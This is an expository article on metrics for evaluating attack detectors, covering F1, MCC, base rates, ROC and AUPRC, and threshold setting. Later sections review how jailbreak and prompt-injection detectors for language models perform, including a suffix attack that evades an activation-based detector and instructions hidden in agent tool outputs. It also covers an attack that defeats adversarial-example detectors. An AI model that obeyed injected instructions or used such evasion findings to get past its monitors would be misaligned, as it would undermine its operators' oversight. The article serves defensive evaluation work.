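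F1 falls from 62.3% to 8.7%. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to score well. A detector that flagged all 10,000 flows would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. Their ordinary average is 50.5%, but F1 is 2%.

### The positive class and the type of average

These formulas treat attacks as the "positive" class, the class the detector is meant to find. If an evaluator treats harmless flows as positive instead, the 9,801 harmless flows that the detector passed become the true positives, and F1 is 99.4% before the attack and 99.0% after it.

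Some papers average F1 across classes. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight, and weighted F1 weights each class by its number of inputs. Micro F1 pools the counts for all classes before applying the formula, so it equals accuracy when every input has exactly one label.

Two other measures use all four cells of the table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of attacks and of harmless inputs that the detector labels correctly:

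balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for random guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong.

| Metric | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
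| F1 for the harmless class | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy and micro F1 | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 54.0% |
| Macro F1 | 80.9% | 53.8% |
| F1 for attacks | 62.3% | 8.7% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.08 |

A paper could report any of four of these figures (five counting micro F1) simply as "F1", and after the attack they range from 8.7% to 99.0%. It therefore has to state which class is positive and which type of average it uses. The mid-range scores are also easy to misread. Of the 53.8 points of macro F1, 49.5 come from the harmless class, so the score doesn't mean that the detector works half the time. The balanced accuracy of 54% is only four points better than random guessing.

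When a paper doesn't say which class it treats as positive, readers can sometimes work it out from the other figures. Hossain and Moriano's paper gives several detectors an F1 of 1.000 for one type of attack without naming the positive class. One of these detectors raised 99 false alarms on data with 5,493 malicious messages. Its F1 for attacks could therefore be at most 2 · 5,493 / (2 · 5,493 + 99), or 0.991, even if it caught every malicious message, so the reported figure is almost certainly for the harmless class. For the other attacks, the paper reports MCC and the numbers of missed attacks and false alarms, which are much more informative.

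Other names vary too. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) uses "attack accuracy" for balanced accuracy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate" from published studies. Some authors use it for the false positive rate (FPR), which before the attack in the example is 1%. Others use it for the share of alarms that are false (52%), the share of attacks missed (10%), or the average of the FPR and the share missed (5.5%). Erbacher also found a paper with a table comparing false alarm rates that other studies had calculated in different ways.

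A single recall figure can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack. If 95 of the 100 malicious flows belong to a flood of requests and five steal data, a detector that misses every theft can still have a recall of 95%. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested detectors on 12 types of attack and found that the rare types often became completely undetectable once an attacker altered them. Reporting recall for each type would reveal such failures.

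### The base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of attacks among all the inputs a system receives. If b is the base rate,

precision = TPR · b / [TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b)]

where TPR is the same as recall. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Only the mix of inputs changes between the rows of this table:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
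| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.94 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 93.1% | 0.92 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 64.6% | 0.68 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 15.9% | 0.29 | 97% |

In the last row, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 95 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so more than 90% of its alarms are false. The same detector would have an F1 of 97% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs.

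Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to intrusion detectors. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate when they judge what a positive test result means. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. With two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

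Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR, a more realistic TPR of 70% lowers that share to 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance much more than the detection rate does.

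The share of unflagged records that are harmless is reassuringly high but useless for judging a detector. Almost every record is harmless, so the share would be at least 99.99% however few intrusions the detector caught.

Axelsson's figures are assumptions about one imaginary site, but the argument depends only on the base rate being very low. It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

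Erbacher used this argument to estimate how many analysts a detector would need. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume published in 2011, handles about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises some 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check about 12 alarms an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts. This probably overstates the problem, because it treats every flagged packet as a separate case. A single connection can produce thousands of packets, and software can merge repeated alarms. Erbacher recommends research into this kind of filtering, and accepts that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions. But the detector would be practical for most organisations only if the number of analysts fell by a factor of thousands.

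#### Choosing between detectors

The base rate can change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose detector X has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, as above, and detector Y has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.05%. On a balanced test, X has the higher F1, 97% against 82%. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, Y has the higher F1, 64% against 16%. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, demonstrate such reversals and warn that researchers could choose the mix of test data on which their own method scores best. They recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting one value.

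Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding attacks from the test set to match their share of real traffic. With 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, matching a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean keeping only ten malicious files, so each miss would lower recall by ten percentage points. It is better to measure TPR and FPR on all the data, then use the formula to calculate precision for any base rate.

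The FPR estimate still has to be accurate. Suppose the TPR is 95% and there is one attack per 1,000 inputs. If the FPR is estimated at 1% from only 1,000 harmless inputs, sampling error alone means that precision could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any base rate, the error in precision can't exceed the larger of the relative errors in TPR and FPR.

### Evaluation errors in published papers

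*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. The most common error, at least partly present in 27 papers (90%), was test data that did not represent the real problem. In 22 papers (73%), the model had learned from information that would not be available in practice. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance measures at least in part.

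The reviewers marked the base-rate fallacy as fully present in three of the 30 papers (10%). Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the papers. The respondents seem to think the fallacy is more widespread, as 77% agreed that it is frequent in security papers. For unsuitable performance measures, 69% agreed. These answers are about the whole field, while the reviewers were judging papers from its most selective conferences and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The 30 papers were also chosen as examples and not at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to security research in general.

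An experiment in the same paper shows how much the choice of metric can matter. The researchers trained two detectors of Android malware on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones. At first the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, and then the researchers replaced them with malicious apps from Google's store:

| Detector | Metric | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google's store |
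|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN | Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

A reader who saw only the accuracy might think that the change hardly mattered. In fact DREBIN missed about four times as many malicious apps in the second test. It had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. (The paper also gives DREBIN an F1 of 97.0% in the first test, with a precision of 96.8%. That must be a small error, because F1 always lies between precision and recall.)

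### Two studies of attacks on intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is a good example of how to report an attack. Alatawi used eight attack methods to make adversarial examples on a surrogate neural network, then tested 15 detectors on them, including the surrogate. The paper states that attacks are the positive class, and reports recall for attacks, balanced accuracy, macro F1 and attack success rate for each detector. Average recall fell from 87% to 67%, while average macro F1 fell only from 86% to 80%.

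One of the detectors, a simple linear classifier, appeared to improve slightly. Its macro F1 rose from 76% to 77%, although its recall fell from 82% to 73%. Macro F1 probably rose because Alatawi added the altered attacks to the original test set, which raised the share of attacks from 18% to 30%. Going by the rounded figures in the paper, this alone would have raised the classifier's precision for attacks from about 53% to about 68%, enough to outweigh the lower recall. If the share had stayed at 18%, macro F1 would have fallen by about three points. Readers can detect this problem only because the paper reports recall and the size of each class.

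The paper also shows why recall alone is not enough. A detector called QDA caught 97% of the unaltered attacks, the same share as several of the best detectors, but its balanced accuracy was only 66%, which means it also flagged about 65% of harmless traffic. The paper's main omission is precision for attacks. It gives precision only for the harmless class, so readers have to calculate what share of alarms would be false. That share would be higher in practice, since few networks receive traffic in which 18% of flows are attacks.

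*RobEns* (Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2024) tested six detectors against four black-box attacks on three datasets, but reported only accuracy and an attack success rate, defined as one minus the accuracy under attack. On one dataset, the ZOO attack had almost no effect on a detector, lowering its accuracy from 74.90% to 74.87%, but its success rate by this definition is 25%.

The detectors in that study also had to name the type of each attack. Mistaking one type for another counts as an error, although the operator would still receive an alarm. Another attack reduced the same detector's accuracy to 11.43%, but readers can't tell whether the errors were mostly malicious traffic classified as harmless, malicious traffic given the wrong type, or false alarms. The paper describes correctly classified harmless inputs as true positives, so recall calculated from its definitions would be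 for harmless traffic rather than malicious traffic. Publishing the full table of true and predicted labels would have shown which errors occurred and let readers calculate recall for malicious traffic, without further experiments.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes close to this standard. It records the counts of true and false positives and negatives for every test set, along with precision, recall and F1 for attacks. It also notes that the largest class can dominate weighted F1.

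### Arguments for and against F1

Debicha and colleagues consider F1 particularly useful when attacks are rare, because it balances precision and recall. F1 also leaves out true negatives, and for this reason *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) considers it well suited to problems in which the class of interest is the smaller one. If a detector correctly passed a million more harmless flows, its accuracy would rise close to 100%, but its F1 for attacks would not change. Erbacher goes further and calls accuracy irrelevant in security, because correctly ignoring a harmless packet has no value.

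Critics object that F1 leaves out true negatives, which are needed to assess how a detector treats harmless inputs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises this objection for programs that judge language models' answers, which are often used to estimate how common a certain kind of answer is. A judge could do badly on negative cases and still have a high F1 if positive cases are common. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate or on which class is called positive.

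This is a good argument when comparing models tested on different data, but balanced accuracy can be a poor guide for an operator. Detector Z, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.01%, has a lower balanced accuracy than detector X, 95% against 97%. On 100,000 inputs with 100 attacks, X catches five more attacks than Z but raises 999 false alarms instead of ten. Most operators would prefer Z, and Z also has the higher F1, 90% against 16%. F1's dependence on the base rate is an advantage here, because the operator's workload depends on it too. This dependence becomes a fault when the test data have a different base rate from the operator's traffic.

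The second objection is that F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, as *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) points out. Suppose one detector catches 90 of 100 attacks with 99 false alarms, and another catches 50 with 11 false alarms. Their F1 scores are 62.3% and 62.1%. If a missed attack does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm, the first detector is better, and an operator protecting a hospital might consider a missed attack thousands of times as harmful.

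F1's defenders can answer this with a more general version of the score:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

Values of β above 1 give more weight to missed attacks. With β = 2, the two detectors score 76% and 54%. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* proposes a score based on an explicit ratio of costs. An operator who knows the costs would do better to use them directly, since β is hard to translate into money or hours of work. Researchers usually don't know the costs, so they should report missed attacks and false alarms separately to let others apply their own costs.

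Supporters of MCC point out that it is high only when the classifier does well in all four cells of the table. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that it is also the same whichever class is treated as positive, so an author can't inflate it by choosing the harmless class as the positive one. But like F1, MCC treats the two kinds of error equally, and *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* warns that it is harder to interpret and can become unstable when one class is extremely rare.

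Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall when attacks are rare, but prefer MCC when the test set contains an unrealistically high share of attacks. MCC doesn't correct for that share. The detector in the base-rate table has an MCC of 0.94 on a balanced test and 0.29 with one attack per 1,000 inputs, so reporting only the first figure would mislead readers much as reporting an F1 of 97% would. Recalculating precision for a realistic base rate corrects for the inflated share directly.

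### What a black-box evaluator needs

All the metrics in this section depend only on true labels and the detector's decisions, so an evaluator can compute them with label-only access. Obtaining suitable data is harder, because the evaluator needs attacks with reliable labels, harmless inputs like those the system will receive, and an estimate of the base rate.

The test set doesn't need a realistic share of attacks, because the evaluator can put the realistic share into the precision formula. However, the formula assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same when that share changes. A detector tested on office traffic may raise many more false alarms in a hospital or a factory, and adjusting for the base rate can't correct that.

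A very low FPR also takes many queries to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is about 3/n. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's requirement of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. An outside evaluator with a small query budget may measure recall quite well but learn almost nothing about the detector's precision in use.

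A detector's operator can estimate precision on real traffic, without knowing the base rate, by investigating a random sample of alarms. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed attacks are in the traffic that the detector passes, and nobody investigates most of that traffic. The operator can add known attacks to the traffic and count how many the detector catches, but this measures recall only for attacks that someone thought to test.

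## ROC curves and detection at low false alarm rates

Recall, precision and F1 describe a detector at a single setting. Most detectors score each input by how much it looks like an attack, then flag everything above a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, preferred it to accuracy because the right threshold depends on how much a user minds misses and false alarms.

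Suppose a detector scores four attacks and five harmless inputs. Each row of this table gives the two rates if the detector flags every input with at least that score:

| Score | Input | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Attack | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Attack | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Harmless | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | Attack | 75% | 20% |
| 0.60 | Harmless | 75% | 40% |
| 0.50 | Harmless | 75% | 60% |
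| 0.40 | Attack | 100% | 60% |
| 0.30 | Harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | Harmless | 100% | 100% |

Going down the table, the curve rises by a quarter at each attack and moves right by a fifth at each harmless input. The area under it, the AUROC, is

0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% + 0.4 × 100% = 0.80

The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. Here, the attack scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

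### Why class proportions leave AUROC unchanged

The ratio of attacks to harmless inputs doesn't affect TPR or FPR, so it doesn't affect the curve. With ten times as many harmless inputs and the same distribution of scores, the attack would score higher in 160 of 200 pairs and the AUROC would still be 0.80.

*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) tests how AUROC changes with the proportion of adversarial examples. The paper's detector works on models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sends an input to one of its end points, and the detector counts how many of these end points differ from those of the most similar training example with the same predicted label. A high count suggests an adversarial example. The AUROC stayed fairly stable when the test set changed from 500 harmless and 500 adversarial examples to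 2,500 harmless and 250 adversarial ones, on all eight datasets and for all three types of tree model.

A ratio of ten to one is still far from real traffic. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested ratios up to 99 to one in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. The median AUROC did not change in their simulations of 10,000 inputs, repeated 1,000 times. Both results assume that the extra harmless inputs resemble the ones already in the test. With very few attacks, the AUROC estimate also becomes noisier, though not biased.

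### Two detectors with the wrong ranking

AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%, although few operators could tolerate an FPR above a few per cent. Suppose detector A's curve passes through the points (1% FPR, 20% TPR) and (5%, 95%), and detector B's passes through (1%, 80%). Straight lines join these points to each other and to the corners (0%, 0%) and (100%, 100%). The areas are

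A: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.575 + 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.95

B: 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.90

where each term is the width of a segment times its average height.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 20% | 80% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 95% | 81% |
| FPR needed for 90% TPR | 4.7% | 50.5% |

At 1% FPR, B catches four times as many attacks as A, despite its lower AUROC. The part of the curve up to 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so B's large lead there adds only 0.003 to its score. The curves cross at an FPR of about 4.2%, so A is the better choice for an operator who can accept 5%.

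Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR avoids this problem. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 1% of harmless inputs, then measures the fraction of attacks that score above it. The evaluator should choose the FPR before seeing the results, because the choice can change which detector catches more attacks.

A partial AUROC covers only the curve up to some maximum FPR. Richardson and colleagues recommend it for people who care mainly about the highest-scoring inputs, and use a maximum of 10% in their example. Up to that limit, A's average TPR is 72% and B's is 77%. With a limit of 20%, A's average is 84% and B's is 80%, so here too the choice of limit can change which one scores higher.

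Some researchers fix the TPR and report the FPR. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) measured the FPR at which detectors of altered text catch 90% of attacks. On this measure A would look more than ten times as good as B, so it suits operators who must catch most attacks. Colombo and colleagues found that a high AUROC did not guarantee a low FPR, and that small differences in AUROC could go with large differences in FPR. Their best detector for one language model had an average AUROC of 0.92 but flagged 32% of unaltered texts when it caught 90% of attacks.

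### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. In the example with nine inputs, precision is 100%, 100%, 75% and 57% when the threshold is set at the score of each of the four attacks in turn. The average of these, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the curve (AUPRC). With ten times as many harmless inputs, it would fall to 0.59. The baseline would fall too, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of attacks.

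Many researchers hold that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one class is rare. The influential paper *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of 20 items, one with ten positives and one with five. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% on both sets has an accuracy of 60% on both, but its precision falls from 60% on the first to 33% on the second. Readers of a ROC plot can easily miss this drop and conclude that the classifier is reliable. Precision is also easier to apply, because it estimates what share of flagged items will be true positives.

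Richardson and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the TPR and FPR at each point on the ROC curve. In one of their simulations, the same point corresponds to a precision of 87% with nine negatives per positive and 39% with 99. In their view, the ROC curve describes the classifier, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one dataset. They also tried to remove the effect of the class mix from AUPRC by subtracting the baseline, dividing by it or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect depends on the shape of the curve.

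McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved how the two areas differ:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) · mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

Both means are over the attacks' scores t. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, F(t) is the share of all inputs flagged at that threshold, and b is the base rate. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs.

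Among the nine inputs, a harmless input with a score of 0.80 ranks just above an attack with 0.70, and another harmless input with 0.50 ranks just above an attack with 0.40. Swapping the scores within either pair raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. Swapping the higher pair raises the AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.89, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85. AUPRC therefore rises more for improvements among the highest scores, whether or not attacks are rare.

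McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the model's eventual use is unknown or when misses do serious harm, and AUPRC when false alarms do much more harm than misses. They warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC made the ranking worse in the group with 1%. A detector tuned this way might improve on email, where attacks are fairly common, and get worse on internal documents, where they are rare. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives.

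The usual claim has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Detectors A and B suggest that neither AUROC nor AUPRC is a reliable way to choose a detector. AUROC ranks A first at every base rate. AUPRC ranks A first when attacks and harmless inputs are equally common (0.94 against 0.92), but B first when one input in 1,000 is an attack (0.06 against 0.02). B is the better detector for an operator with rare attacks and a tight limit on false alarms, but AUPRC ranks it first only if the test set has a realistic base rate, and few do. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that operators need to know precision, but operators can calculate it from the TPR and FPR at the threshold they intend to use.

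### Jailbreak detectors at 1% and 5% FPR

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same kind of reversal in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal activations or gradients, on four open models and twelve families of jailbreak. A fifth detector used only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. The researchers set thresholds on about 1,000 real users' prompts, with a false-positive budget of 1% or 5%, and checked the actual FPR on 500 others. These are the averages over the twelve families for one of the models, Llama-3:

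| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% budget | TPR at 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK has the highest AUROC, but at the 1% false alarm budget the linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) catches an average of 41.6% of attacks, more than twice as many as MTK. That was the best average for any internal detector on any of the four models. Perplexity does almost as well as MTK at 1%, although its AUROC is not far above random guessing. It catches every prompt in one attack family, which adds a strange-looking suffix to the request, but misses most attacks written in fluent language. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt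 GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

Averages over families hide larger failures on individual families. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the suffix attack but caught only 0.2% of the attack prompts. This happens when nearly all the attacks score above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks at an actual FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Because a small change in the threshold can change the TPR this much, evaluators should also report results at nearby thresholds.

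The suffix prompts all contained the same harmful request, so the researchers built another set with 850 different requests. Without the suffix, MTK caught 93.5% of these on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. With it, MTK caught only 11.2% and 0.7%, although the suffix makes the prompts easy for a perplexity detector to catch.

MTK's scores also depend on the 1,600 harmless and harmful example prompts with which it compares each new prompt. When the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts resembling the suffix attack, MTK's TPR for that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the suffix attack also fell. Developers who improve a detector against one attack should therefore retest it against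 all the others.

### Prompt-injection detectors on matched and shifted tests

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry. The agent gets this text by calling software tools, and the detector screens each tool's output before the agent reads it. Without using a language model, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks. Liu also ran the same calls with attacks planted in the data to identify which outputs the attacks altered.

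The matched test set used three attack templates and contained 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. The shifted set used five other templates, with 975 harmless and 720 injected outputs. Liu also tested the detectors on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for five of the detectors:

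| Detector | AgentDojo, matched | AgentDojo, shifted | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

New attack templates made little difference, and ten of the fifteen detectors did better on them than on the matched set. The new templates were only mildly different, since two of the five are variants of one in the matched set. Changing the surrounding data had a much larger effect. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Liu used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the detector rankings agreed across datasets. The value was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo,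 and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

Training data explain much of this. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, although not on the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This training did not help PIGuard detect the same instructions in tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions it had seen and 55.8% of the outputs containing new ones.

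PIGuard's results at its default threshold can also be misleading. At that threshold, it caught about 74% of the injections in the matched set but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. One harmless output, a simple confirmation that a password had been updated, scored 1.00. When harmless outputs score that high, a threshold strict enough for a 1% FPR also misses most attacks.

Even a false positive rate of 1% per tool output may be too high for an agent, because one false alarm can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks produce about 3.5 tool outputs each, so this rate would block about 3.5% of harmless tasks if false alarms were independent. The ProtectAI v2 detector flagged 30% of clean outputs at its default threshold and would have blocked 69% of tasks. Evaluators should therefore report false alarms per task as well as per output.

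### Thresholds that fail on new inputs

Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, on harmless inputs that may differ from later traffic.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with an FPR limit of 5%. On real users' prompts, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Because 200 prompts determine a threshold only roughly, chance alone could plausibly have raised the FPR to about 9%. There were 20 combinations of detector and model, counting the perplexity detector, and 19 of them exceeded the limit on each of two sets of real prompts.

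Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly prompts is too low for real traffic. MTK and the linear probe give Dolly prompts lower scores partly because their reference data also include Dolly prompts. MTK had a lower FPR when its thresholds came from equally small samples of real prompts, so the small size of the Dolly sample does not explain the extra false positives.

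Correcting the threshold can show that a detector is much weaker than it seemed. With the Dolly threshold, GradSafe caught 75.4% of attacks on Mistral, but its FPR on real prompts was 30.4%. With a threshold set on real prompts to meet the 5% FPR limit, it caught only 35.0%.

A threshold can also be too strict. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, set their detector's threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on one set of harmless image questions. On a second harmless set, their reported F1 of 0.988 for the model LLaVA implies an FPR of about 2.5%, below the 10% expected from the threshold. On a third, the average score was 0.107, well above the threshold of 0.075, so the detector would probably flag many of its questions. The average AUROC differs little between the two, at 0.9999 with the second set and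 0.98 with the third.

The choice of harmless inputs can change the FPR even within one dataset. When Colombo and colleagues drew different random samples of unaltered film reviews, the FPR at 90% TPR varied by more than 30 percentage points for two attacks. Operators should set thresholds on their own recent traffic and measure the actual FPR on a separate sample. That traffic may contain unnoticed attacks, which would push the threshold up. This was probably a minor problem in Tehabsim and colleagues' data, since removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed the results very little.

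### Attack success at a fixed FPR

When a detector protects a classifier, the attacker has to fool both. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, therefore measure the attack success rate with the detector's FPR held fixed:

success at N% FPR = (altered inputs that fool the classifier and pass the detector) / (inputs attacked)

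The evaluator first sets the threshold so that the detector flags N% of harmless inputs. Otherwise, a defender could reduce the attacker's success to zero by flagging every input.

How often an attack succeeds without being detected can't be calculated from separate success and detection rates. The evaluator has to check both conditions on each input. Similarly, how often altered traffic is both valid and misclassified can't be calculated from the separate rates of each.

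An attacker who optimises against only the classifier or only the detector may fail to fool the other. Bryniarski and colleagues designed their attack so that progress against one does not undo progress against the other, and used it to defeat four published detectors. The attack requires gradients from both models, but measuring success at N% FPR does not. When the target is itself a malware detector, this metric is the share of altered malicious files that the detector misses at that threshold.

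### Curves in a black-box setting

A tester who receives the detector's scores can draw the whole ROC curve without seeing inside the model. With label-only access, the tester learns only whether the detector flagged each input, which gives one point on the curve, at the operator's threshold. A service that returns "low", "medium" or "high" gives two points.

Software will still calculate an "AUROC" from a single point by joining it to the corners with straight lines. The result is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which is the balanced accuracy. For detector A, this gives 0.595 at the 1% threshold but 0.95 at the 5% threshold. A's point at 1% FPR is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.20 to 0.99. A label-only tester should report the TPR and FPR at that point and omit the AUROC.

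Such a tester also can't move the threshold to 1% FPR, so results for two services may come from different points on their curves. A service with a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the other is better on those inputs, but if both its rates are higher, the comparison depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. With few queries, the tester can also get only a rough estimate of a low FPR.

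A ROC curve describes a detector's performance against one set of attacks, and an attacker can choose others. Devos and colleagues also tested a detector that flags inputs on which the model is unsure. On one dataset of speech sounds, harmless examples had an average score of 0.017, and adversarial examples with the smallest possible changes averaged 0.68, so they were easy to detect. When the attack could make larger changes, the average for adversarial examples fell to 0.008, because the model had become very confident in its wrong answers. The AUROC dropped below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate harmless examples as more suspicious than adversarial ones, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

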